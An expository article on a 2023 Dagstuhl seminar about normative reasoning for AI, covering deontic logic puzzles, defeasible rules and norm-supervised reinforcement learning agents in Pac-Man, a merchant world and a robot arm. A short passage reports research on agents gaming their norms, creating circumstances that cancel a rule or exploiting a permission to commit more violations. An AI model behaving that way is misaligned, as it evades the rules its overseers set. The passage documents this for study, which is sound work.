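# Dagstuhl Seminar 23151: Normative Reasoning for AI (April 2023)

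## The seminar and the logical problem behind it

Dagstuhl Seminar 23151, *Normative Reasoning for AI*, was a research meeting about how AI systems can reason about obligations, permissions and rights. It brought 33 people to Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in south-western Germany, from 10 to 14 April 2023. The participants used "norm" to mean a rule or shared expectation that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that people and machines can violate. Speed limits are norms, and so is the expectation that someone who breaks a promise will apologise. Normative reasoning means working out what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation.

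A Dagstuhl Seminar is less formal than a conference. Schloss Dagstuhl says the seminars are for exchanging "results, ideas, sketches, and open problems", with less emphasis on finished work. Two to four established researchers propose a topic and a list of about 25 or 40 guests, which should include both well-known and younger researchers. The centre's Scientific Directorate reviews the list. Attendance is by invitation only, except for a small programme through which junior researchers can apply.

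The seminar's organisers were Agata Ciabattoni, a logician at TU Wien; John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland; Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen; and Leendert van der Torre, a computer scientist at the University of Luxembourg. Participants came mainly from knowledge representation (the part of AI that stores knowledge as logical statements and draws inferences from them), multiagent systems, AI and law, AI ethics and explainable AI. A few came from more distant fields, including the psychologist Bertram Malle and the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann.

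The programme opened on Tuesday morning, when each participant had one slide and one minute to introduce themselves. After that, Schloss Dagstuhl's published schedule lists 23 talk slots up to Thursday noon, nine of 30 minutes and fourteen of 15, for a total of eight hours. Breakout sessions took a similar amount of time, on Wednesday and Thursday afternoons and Friday morning.

*Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, records the results in 23 pages: 19 talk abstracts, reports from five working groups, and one open problem. Slavkovik, Pedro Cabalar, Eric Pacuit and Henry Prakken were scheduled to speak but have no abstracts, and the abstracts include a talk by Guido Governatori, discussed below, that was not on the schedule. Most abstracts are a paragraph or two long. They are a good guide to what people were working on in 2023, but only a rough guide to how well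 it worked.

The organisers grouped the week under four themes. "From AI and law to AI ethics" was about borrowing methods from researchers who have long represented legal codes as formal systems. "Deontic explanations" concerned answers that have to refer to a set of norms, such as answers to "Why must I wear a face mask?" "Defeasible deontic logic and formal argumentation" covered default norms that exceptions and stronger rules can override, as well as methods for computing which arguments can be accepted despite objections. "From theory to tools" covered software, including ways to combine normative reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error.

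One of these themes changed between the invitation and the organisers' later summary, both of which are on Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Reasoning for AI* page. In the invitation, the organisers named both bioethics and the field of AI and law as possible models for AI ethics, but they explained only the case for bioethics. They argued that bioethicists gave up on applying grand moral theories from the top down because nobody knows which theory is true, the theories often give no clear verdict on a complicated case, and a decision needs a justification that most people can understand. AI ethics, they argued, faces the same difficulties. The summary drops bioethics and keeps only AI and law as the model. The organisers gave no reason for the change, but the guest list may explain it, since it included many people who work on legal reasoning.

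The Dagstuhl Report is the only joint statement from the week, and it contains no agreed list of recommendations. The seminar's results do not include a manifesto, which is normal for the format. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Perspectives* page describes a manifesto as a statement of research directions that policy makers should also be able to use, and as the distinguishing result of a different kind of meeting, the Perspectives Workshop. Manifestos from those workshops are published in the series *Dagstuhl Manifestos*.

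### Obligation as a kind of necessity

Most of the talks share an underlying logical problem that is older than AI. Norms can typically be violated, they have exceptions, and they conflict with each other, and simple logics handle all of this badly. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, treat the possibility of violation as the main difference between norms and other constraints. For example, a wall and a "no entry" sign both keep people out of a room, but people can still walk past the sign. A machine that reasons with norms therefore needs rules for what to conclude once a norm has been violated.

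Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) credits the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright with establishing it as a field of symbolic logic in 1951. If O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", the other two notions can be defined using O. An act is forbidden when its omission is obligatory (O¬*p*, where ¬ means "not"), and it is permitted when its omission is not obligatory (¬O¬*p*).

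Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the simplest well-studied system of this kind. It adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- If it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*).
- Obligations never conflict: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*.
- Whatever is a theorem of the logic is also obligatory. Logicians mostly accept this one for technical convenience.

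People usually picture SDL in terms of possible worlds. Relative to any world, at least one world is acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in it. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds. The actual world need not be acceptable, so SDL can consistently describe a violation, such as "Jones ought to go, and Jones does not go." The trouble starts when we add a sentence about what Jones should do now.

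### Jones and his neighbours

Obligations that apply only once another obligation has been violated are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists several: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if the books are not back by the due date, you must pay a fine. Much of the law on damages and punishment has this shape. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed with four sentences that SDL cannot represent it:

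1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that if Jones goes, he tells them to expect him.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. Jones does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the other three. A good formalisation should preserve both features.

Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t*, and ¬*g*. The first two formulas imply O*t* (Jones ought to tell) by the first principle of SDL. The last two imply O¬*t* (Jones ought not to tell) by ordinary logic. SDL does not allow obligations to conflict, so this translation turns four harmless sentences into a contradiction.

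The obvious response is to blame the translation. It puts the "ought" outside the "if" in one conditional sentence and inside it in the other, and perhaps the two should match. Each sentence can take either form, so there are only four combinations.

| "If he goes, he tells" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell" | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Contradiction |
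| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | The rule for not going follows from the duty to go |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | The rule for going follows from the fact that he does not go |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Both of these redundancies |

The redundancies come from the way classical logic treats "if". A conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, whatever comes after it. Jones does not go, so "if he goes, he ought to tell" is automatically true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". The other redundancy works the same way one level up. In every acceptable world Jones goes, so in every acceptable world "if he does not go, he does not tell" is true for want of a case to test it, and "if he does not go, he tells" is just as true. A rule that SDL would accept equally well in its opposite form gives Jones no guidance. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in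 *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, put all four combinations through a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and reported the same four verdicts. (Christoph Benzmüller attended the seminar, and the encodings belong to LogiKEy, a framework for testing such logics by computer.)

Another quick repair is to drop the principle that obligations never conflict, which some philosophers reject anyway because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. This does not help much here, because Jones would still have a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, which nobody would read into Chisholm's story. Worse, no world could satisfy both duties, so there would be no acceptable worlds, and every act would count as obligatory because there would be no acceptable world in which it fails to happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a stranger result, which philosophers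 call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, you break it, and so you ought to apologise. SDL and its close relatives then combine the two duties into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

Governatori, who works on legal reasoning, instead questioned the paradox itself in his talk "Is the Chisholm paradox a paradox?", which followed his workshop paper *A Short Note on the Chisholm Paradox* (2019). According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, he presented a logically equivalent version of Chisholm's four sentences and argued that it does not sound consistent in plain language. If he is right, that is awkward for everyone who uses the paradox to test logics. The test requires a logic to match our sense that the sentences are consistent, and that sense is a weak standard if it changes with the wording.

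A defender of the paradox can reply, however, that sentences are logically equivalent only according to some logic, and that the dispute is over how to treat "if". Classical logic equates "if he does not go, he ought not to tell" with "either he goes, or he ought not to tell", but many speakers would hear a difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that showing one such set of sentences to be inconsistent would not show that the others are, and its own example, about a promise and an apology, looks consistent. Governatori's argument seems best taken as a warning about how far intuitions can be trusted. He used it to derive some requirements for logics meant for legal reasoning, not to defend SDL.

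### Two meanings of "ought"

Most logicians concluded that conditional obligation needs its own symbol. They write O(*t* | *g*) for "*t* is obligatory given *g*", and in the most common reading this is true when *t* holds in all the best of the worlds where *g* holds. Chisholm's sentences then cause no contradiction or redundancy, because Jones goes and tells in the best worlds overall, but keeps quiet in the best of the worlds where he stays at home.

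It is harder to say when one may drop the condition and conclude that Jones simply ought to do something. Two natural rules allow this. Factual detachment goes from "he is not going" and "if he is not going, he ought not to tell" to "he ought not to tell". Deontic detachment goes from "he ought to go" and "if he goes, he ought to tell" to "he ought to tell". Accepting both without restriction brings back the contradiction, and logicians disagree about which to keep.

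Each choice has a problem. For factual detachment, the problem is James Forrester's 1984 example, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If Doe is in fact going to kill her, factual detachment yields an obligation to kill her gently, although he could still not kill her at all. The best-worlds reading avoids this because it supports only deontic detachment, but it implies that Jones, who is not going, ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, finds this result "deeply unsatisfactory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, for example once the last train has left.

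José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead separated two kinds of ought. In their logic, the Jones in the example ideally ought to go and tell, but actually ought not to tell, now that he has decided to stay. The two statements do not contradict each other because they use different operators. Critics reply that the word "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way, and that someone deciding what to do still has to ask which of the two to follow.

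*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) includes this logic among those it uses to verify the reasoning of language models. Kjos-Hanssen's *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) proves that Carmo and Jones's latest version still gives wrong results. If a student whose grade is A or B ought to have the A, and a student whose grade is C or D ought to have the C, the axioms imply that a student who has missed the A but could still get a B ought to get a C.

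### Fences, exceptions and priorities

Violation is only half of the difficulty. The other half is that rules have exceptions, and an exception can look a lot like a violation. A standard example concerns the regulations for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. An inland owner who has put up a brown fence has broken two rules. Painting it white repairs only one breach, because the fence still should not be there. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner by the sea may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues read the rules as also allowing that fence to be any colour, since there is no breach for white paint to make up for.

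SDL fails on both counts. If there is a fence inland, there ought to be a white fence. A white fence is a fence, and in SDL whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so there ought to be a fence. That contradicts the rule against fences. In the seaside case, "there ought to be no fence" and "there may be a fence" contradict each other in SDL. Learning that the cottage is by the sea cannot remove the prohibition, because in classical logic new information never cancels an old conclusion. A drafter could rewrite the prohibition as "no fence, unless the cottage is by the sea", but would have to rewrite it again for every further exception, including those nobody has thought of yet.

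Hatschka and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to treat both rules as exceptions and allow any fence that is white. Doing so would partly remove the original prohibition, and an inland owner with a white fence would seem to have complied in full.

Won makes the same distinction with the example of Jones. If helping the neighbours would merely be a good thing to do, and bad weather has stopped all the trains, then it is no longer true that Jones ought to go, because circumstances have overridden the recommendation. But if Jones is a firefighter whose job is to help them, and he has missed the last train, his duty stands and he has failed in it, even though he can no longer get there. In both cases he should do the same thing next, and he should not tell the neighbours he is coming. The difference matters afterwards, when someone asks whether Jones owes an apology or deserves a penalty.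 A system that only picks the next action could therefore overlook the difference, but one that has to account for its conduct could not.

Rules can also conflict without either being an exception to the other, and then they need an order of priority. In an example that goes back to Plato, a mother has agreed to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. Her obligation to the child clearly takes priority, but SDL gives priority to neither obligation. It treats the two as contradictory, and from a contradiction it follows that everything is obligatory.

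Logicians call a norm defeasible if it holds by default but an exception or a stronger rule can override it. Reasoning with such norms has to be nonmonotonic, which means that new facts may lead to a conclusion being withdrawn. Many logics do this, and new ones keep appearing. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) treats both a version of Chisholm's puzzle about a manager and a budget and a case with an exception, in which you ought not to kill a dog unless it is attacking a child. According to *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (2022), normative reasoning today usually relies on logics other than standard deontic logic (SDL), whose name the paper calls a misnomer. Few nonmonotonic logics for norms come with software fast enough for a machine that has to act. For practical use, the seminar's working group on autonomous agents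 named two candidates that combine defeasibility with efficient solvers: defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic with exceptions and priorities, and answer set programming, a general method for stating problems as logical rules.

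## A Pac-Man agent that has to obey rules

The working group that proposed defeasible deontic logic (DDL) and answer set programming (ASP) was considering autonomous agents such as self-driving cars, drones and robot nannies. According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, the group compared two ways of making such agents follow norms. A logic-based system states the norms as explicit rules and uses a prover to work out what they require. It can be slow and handles raw sensor data and chance poorly. Machine learning handles both well, and designers can use penalties to discourage bad behaviour. But the resulting agent is opaque, its norms are hard to change one at a time, and it was unclear how to extend the method to a complicated set of norms.

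All the participants agreed to combine the two. They planned to translate the norms into a form that a computer can process quickly, and then build reasoning about those norms into the agent's training. They expected the training step to be the hardest, and looked for help from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep learning agents out of dangerous states, and from research that constrains machine learning with logical formulas. Two members of the group, Ciabattoni and Governatori, had already helped build a system that joined a prover to a learning agent, and had tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man.

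### How the normative supervisor works

At each step of reinforcement learning (RL), the agent is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a numerical reward. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the systems below, the agent learns an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to take the action with the highest estimate. This procedure steers the agent away from breaking a norm only if breaking it reduces its reward.

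In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze and eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. If it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can then eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" variant, a norm forbids eating ghosts, so the agent has to forgo those points to comply.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, placed a separate reasoning module, the normative supervisor, between the agent's view of the game and its learned policy. At every move, the supervisor does the following:

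1. It turns the state of the game into facts: where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, and which ghosts are scared.
2. It adds the norms, written as DDL rules.
3. A prover called SPINdle derives which of the five possible actions (four directions and "stop") the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
5. If no action is left, the supervisor looks for the least bad one.

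DDL has three types of rule. A strict rule always yields its conclusion, whereas exceptions and stronger rules can override a defeasible one. A defeater can block a defeasible rule but can't establish a conclusion itself, so it is a natural way to write a permission. In the holiday cottage example, "by the sea there may be a fence" blocks the prohibition on fences without requiring anyone to build one. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. In the vegan game, which rarely needed more than 50 rules, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

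A rule against eating ghosts is not enough, because "eat" is not among Pac-Man's five actions. Besides regulative norms, which command, forbid or permit, the supervisor needs constitutive norms, which define things. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is close enough to end up in the same cell. Because the ghosts move at random, the supervisor forbids any move that could lead to eating one.

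To find the least bad action, the supervisor assumes in turn that Pac-Man ought to take each one, and reruns the prover each time. An action's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that the assumption defeats. This method was inspired by Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The count gives a trivial norm as much weight as a serious one.

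Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues ran 1,000 games in a maze of 20 by 11 cells with two ghosts. An agent trained only to score points ate 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of its games. With the supervisor, the same type of agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game and won 90.7%. Nearly all the remaining violations in the supervisor's log happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it could not keep Pac-Man out of that position.

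The supervisor could also apply a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they replayed a logged position in which every move broke the norm, the supervisor now recommended only "stop".

### Filtering, punishing and doing both

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, then moved the prover into training. The agent learns one set of estimates for the game's score and another for compliance, and it receives a penalty whenever the prover derives that the norms forbid its chosen action. The norms were also more abstract than before. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

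The test used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost and 11 food pellets. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 68.5% | 0.851 | 441.71 |
| Learner punished for violations | 82.0% | 0.142 | 433.74 |
| Plain learner with supervisor | 46.6% | 0 | 25.22 |
| Punished learner with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 | 448.23 |

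With punishment alone, Pac-Man still ate about one ghost every seven games. The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but Pac-Man lost more than half its games. The combination did best on wins and score, and its one violation in 1,000 games happened by accident when Pac-Man ate the power pellet and ran into the ghost at the same moment.

Filtering alone hurts play because the plain learner makes its estimates as if it were allowed to eat ghosts. It follows a plan that depends on a forbidden move, and when the supervisor removes that move, it has to take another action that may not help it. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at the gate of a private road when it could have taken another route from the start. The damage depends on the layout, and in a larger maze the plain learner won about as often with the supervisor (91.1% of games) as without it (90.8%).

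Training with penalties also had problems. One agent trained this way ranked compliance strictly above the score. On the small grid it behaved exactly like one that used a weighted sum of the two, but in the larger maze it stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any rules.

It also mishandled contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent can do *a*, *b* or *c*. It ought to do *a*, but if it does not, it ought to do *b*. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to do *a* implies that *b* and *c* are forbidden. In Neufeld's encoding this implication is strict and overrides the defeasible rule in favour of *b*, so the agent receives the same penalty for *b* as for *c* and never learns that *b* is better than *c*. Neufeld suggested penalties that grow with the number of norms violated, but left open whether an agent could learn such cases without the supervisor's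 help.

### Norms as penalties in answer set programming

In ASP, the same task is a search for "answer sets", the sets of facts that satisfy the rules. Hatschka and colleagues used an extension called weak constraints, which an answer set may break by incurring a penalty. Each has a weight, which is the size of the penalty, and a level, which is its priority. The solver first minimises the penalties at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties.

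Their encoding lets the solver guess whether each action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent does it. Every obligation or prohibition adds a one-point penalty at the lowest level, so the solver introduces one only when the norms, encoded one level up, give a reason for it. In the fence example, an answer set incurs a penalty if it omits the prohibition on fences, unless the cottage is by the sea. If there is a fence, it also incurs a penalty for omitting the duty to have a white one, with the same exception. An inland owner with a white fence therefore gets one penalty, and one with a brown fence gets two.

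This gets the comparison right, but the encoding excludes any answer set in which the agent does something forbidden. Once a fence is standing inland, the prohibition can no longer appear in the answer, and only the penalty remains. Anyone who wanted to know which rule the owner had broken would have to infer it from the penalties. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, instead write obligations as hard constraints, which exclude every answer set that breaks them. Hard constraints carry no penalties, so their method relies on selectively including or excluding norms when they conflict.

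Hatschka and colleagues replaced DDL with their encoding in the Pac-Man supervisor, which improved speed more clearly than compliance. In the vegan game, Pac-Man ate 0.031 ghosts per game instead of 0.043 and won 91.2% of its games instead of 90.7%. The average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. In a "vegetarian" game, in which only the blue ghost is off limits, they reported that Pac-Man ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game, against 0.01 with the DDL supervisor. But the DDL figure matches a preliminary run of 100 games, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues also published a full run of 1,000 games, in which Pac-Man ate none with the DDL supervisor.

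### Can a logic of time represent norms?

Much of the work on safe RL states its requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Governatori objected to using LTL for law. He had planned to talk about problems for deontic logic in general, but concentrated on LTL after hearing some of the other presentations. He argued that when researchers use LTL to check whether business processes comply with regulations, it either cannot express some aspects of norms or gives results that contradict the expected legal outcome.

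Contrary-to-duty obligations show the difficulty. For example, a travelling merchant must always stay out of dangerous areas, but if he enters one and bandits attack, he must hand over his goods. If we join these two requirements into one LTL formula, the second makes no difference. A merchant who never enters a dangerous area satisfies both automatically, and if he does enter one, the whole formula is false whatever he does next.

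In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan accepted that no LTL formula faithfully expresses an obligation, but still used a version of LTL. They started from the restraining bolt, a safe RL technique named after a device for controlling droids in *Star Wars*. The original technique gives an agent extra reward when its history satisfies a temporal formula. A small automaton for each formula tracks the relevant history, so the agent can learn rules that depend on what happened earlier.

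Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms, because an agent also complies whenever the condition does not arise. In one small example, where the merchant must not cut wood, no reward for compliance worked with a typical discount on future rewards. The reward had to exceed about 103 points to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but stay below about 60 points to keep the merchant from lingering in a dangerous area to collect it at every step.

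Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the technique. They wrote a formula for the violation of each norm and gave each violation its own penalty. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over his goods during an attack. He handed over his goods in one dangerous area that he had to cross, then avoided a second that he could bypass. To handle exceptions, they added a reward that cancels the penalty. When he was banned from cutting wood unless he carried none, he cut wood exactly once. He also learned to take a shorter, less profitable route to meet a sunset deadline.

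These results do not refute Governatori, because the temporal formulas only describe what happened, while the penalties express what the agent ought to do. Unlike DDL, the system cannot derive an obligation from other norms, but the agent does not need to run a prover at every training step. The main weakness was that the researchers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

### Putting the norms in order

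Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan removed that guesswork in the next paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2025, a leading AI conference. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each norm as a separate objective alongside the agent's ordinary task. For each norm, the agent learns to estimate how many violations lie ahead, with later violations counting for less. The designer ranks the norms from most to least important instead of setting penalties.

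From all possible policies, the method first selects those that minimise violations of the most important norm. From these, it selects those that minimise violations of the next norm, and so on down the ranking. If several policies remain, it chooses the one that does best at the agent's own task.

The paper proves that, without a ranking of the norms, some policy minimises the violations of every norm at once if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms. This condition rules out dilemmas, in which obeying one norm means breaking another. The paper also proves that, with a complete ranking, a policy that respects the ranking always exists, even without this condition. It gives an algorithm for turning the ranking into penalties, and proves that every policy that is optimal under those penalties respects the ranking.

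These guarantees apply to optimal policies, which an agent may not reach with limited training. They also apply to discounted violations. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation seven steps away counts for less than half as much as one now, so the best policy may be to postpone a violation rather than avoid it.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in three versions of the merchant's world:

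- **Conflicting norms.** The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, less importantly, stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market passed through at least one such area. With only the norm about danger, he circled near his home until time ran out. With both norms in order, he crossed one dangerous area and avoided a second, although the route through it offered more resources.
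- **A contrary-to-duty obligation.** The merchant again handed over his goods in the dangerous area he could not avoid and stayed out of the other. The algorithm set the penalties at 2.9 and 67.7, where the researchers had earlier chosen 5 and 120 by hand.
- **A change in the norms.** A ban on cutting wood acquired an exception after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second, and obeyed the ban from then on.

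In the first test, the more important norm had the smaller penalty, 15.5 against 57.5. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and a merchant who never reaches the market loses his sales even without a penalty.

Computing those two penalties took about two and a half hours on a small map. The algorithm first collects every policy that is best for some choice of penalties, and in the worst case the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Each additional norm also multiplies the number of states. To collect the policies, the algorithm uses a form of value iteration, which ordinarily requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, although the paper is about agents that learn without such knowledge. The researchers describe the computational demands as "steep" and also say that Q-learning with a table of states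 is unsuitable for complex settings.

### From games to a simulated robot

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), supervised by van der Torre, builds on Neufeld's punished learner. Its agent learns under the guidance of advisers who represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation. An algorithm extracts the arguments from data, so designers don't have to write them all by hand. The thesis also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms, for instance by creating the circumstances that cancel one.

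Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had already seen something similar in Pac-Man when they tried a rule that let the agent eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. The agent broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the ordinary vegan norm. The researchers concluded that points from the permitted ghosts had led the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

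*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) moved from games to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. Governatori is a co-author, and the system combines the working group's two candidates by running DDL rules on his ASP implementation. The rules put the centre cell off limits unless a sign turns green, and require the robot to move the cube out if it ends up there without permission. A neural network predicts from camera images where each push would leave the cube. The prover checks the prediction against the rules, and the planner discards pushes that would break them.

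Over 400 runs, a robot without the rules kept the cube entirely out of forbidden cells about 11% of the time. With the rules it did so 64.7% of the time, but its task completion rate fell from 99.8% to 66.2%. Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception and prediction, since a robot that received the cube's true position from the simulator complied in 93% of runs. Adding a safety margin of four centimetres around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

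The same errors caused false alarms. In 68 of the 129 cases where the duty to leave the centre cell came into force, the cube was not there. Compliance also depended on the rule's wording. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the ban on the centre cell alone, the robot complied in 94.8% of runs if only the middle of the cube counted, but in 65.5% if any part of it did.

The Pac-Man and merchant programs gave their agents exact facts, such as the position of every ghost. The robot had to work out its facts from images, but it had only one cube to follow, and the researchers had locked the cube's rotation to simplify the task. In their 2024 paper, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan hoped to move to more complex environments, such as driving simulators. The working group had in mind cars on real roads, beyond the simulator stage.

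## Explaining and justifying decisions: precedents, proofs and a robot childminder

When a computer's decision affects people, they ask why it was made. Joris Hulstijn and van der Torre argued at the seminar that where norms are involved, people need a deontic explanation, which answers a "why" question with a reason relative to a set of norms.

The organisers' question "Why must I wear a face mask?" can have a causal or a deontic answer. A causal answer might describe the wave of infections that led the government to act, or the guard who turns away anyone without a mask. Both could be true without explaining why the duty applies to the person asking. A deontic answer would be that train passengers must wear masks, you are on a train, and none of the exemptions covers you. The organisers also imagined someone asking why they may not go out at night when another person may. The answer has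 to cite both a curfew and an exception, perhaps for nurses on night shifts, that covers only the other person.

According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, scientific explanations are mainly about causes and uncertainty, while deontic explanations also involve preferences, norms, sanctions and actions. Deontic explanations are practical, because people usually ask for them when deciding what to do. They also depend on whose norms are in force, so a passenger who crosses a border may get a different answer although nothing about the passenger has changed. An explanation may be correct even if the rule it cites is bad.

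### What counts as explaining an AI system?

A working group of nine tried to clarify what researchers mean when they call for explainable AI. Most members provisionally distinguished three terms. An explanation is an account of how a system got from a particular input to its decision, including the reason or cause, and is important for detecting bias. An explication helps a user understand how the system behaves. A justification is an argument, made after the decision, that the decision is reasonable or normatively acceptable. The group disagreed substantially about the exact definitions, and some members thought it would be more useful to list the tasks that people call "explanation".

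They used the example of a system that reads a patient's description and predicts whether the patient will be alive in five years. They identified four tasks:

1. Extract the mechanism that leads from the description to the prediction. This is for the system's designers, and it is only possible if the system is interpretable.
2. Make that mechanism accessible to users. A designer may be satisfied with a proof about which arguments survive all objections, but a user needs a text in ordinary language.
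3. Compare "Why did the system predict that the patient will be alive?" with "Why is it reasonable to think so?" If the answers agree, there is more reason to trust the system. If the system is a black box, only the second question has an answer, and that answer is a justification.
4. Check that the system reached its decision without violating the relevant norms.

The last task does not fit the group's definition of justification very well. A justification is given after the decision, but whether the system broke a norm in reaching that decision depends on how it reached it. For example, a hospital might forbid the use of ethnicity in such predictions. A doctor could still defend a prediction with sound medical arguments even if the system had relied on the patient's ethnicity.

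Antonino Rotolo, a legal theorist in the group, explained in a talk that legal theory usually puts justification first and treats explanation as depending on it. He noted that the justification for a legal decision usually also explains it, but an explanation need not justify it. For example, a judge's bad temper might explain a harsh sentence without justifying it, whereas the statute that justifies a sentence normally also explains why the judge imposed it. This assumes that judges decide for the reasons they give. It is much less safe to assume the same of a neural network whose justification comes from a separate program.

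### How precedents bind a childminder

In common-law countries, courts have to respect earlier decisions. Horty and others in AI and law have modelled this practice mathematically. In a talk on joint work with Horty and Pacuit, Ilaria Canavotto proposed using it to give machines their norms. People would decide particular cases as they came up, and the norms would build up from their decisions, so nobody would have to write a full code of conduct in advance. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* similarly describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and amending rules.

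Canavotto (2022) gives the exact definitions in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side, and it gets stronger as factors are added. A case consists of the set *X* of factors present, an outcome, and the reason *R* that the decision-maker gave for the outcome. Every factor in *R* must also be in *X*.

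Whoever decides a case ranks *R*, and any reason at least as strong as *R*, above every opposing reason that was present. In symbols, an opposing reason *U* ranks below a reason *V* if *U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*. Later decisions must not reverse any of these rankings.

Canavotto's talk discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. To see how it could work, take an invented household. Mia wants to play outside. She has finished her homework and has a friend with her, but it is getting dark. Her father lets her go, and gives her finished homework as the reason. He has now ranked finished homework above approaching darkness. The next evening the robot is in charge:

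- Mia's brother Ben has finished his homework, it is getting dark, and he is alone. The robot must let him go. If it refused because of the dark, it would rank darkness above homework and contradict the father.
- On another evening Ben has finished his homework and it is getting dark, but he also has a cold. The robot may decide either way, because the father has never weighed homework against a cold. If it refuses, however, its reason has to include the cold.

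If Ben asks why he may go out, the robot can answer that he has finished his homework, and that his father decided in Mia's case that this outweighs the fact that it is dark. This is a deontic explanation in which the family's past decisions are the set of norms.

The reason the father gives matters. If he had cited both the homework and the friend, Ben's case would have been weaker than Mia's, and the robot could have kept him in. Horty's simpler "result model" always treats decisions this way. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes it as the special case in which the reason contains every factor that favoured the outcome. The result model therefore constrains the robot less, but it also works when people have recorded only their decisions.

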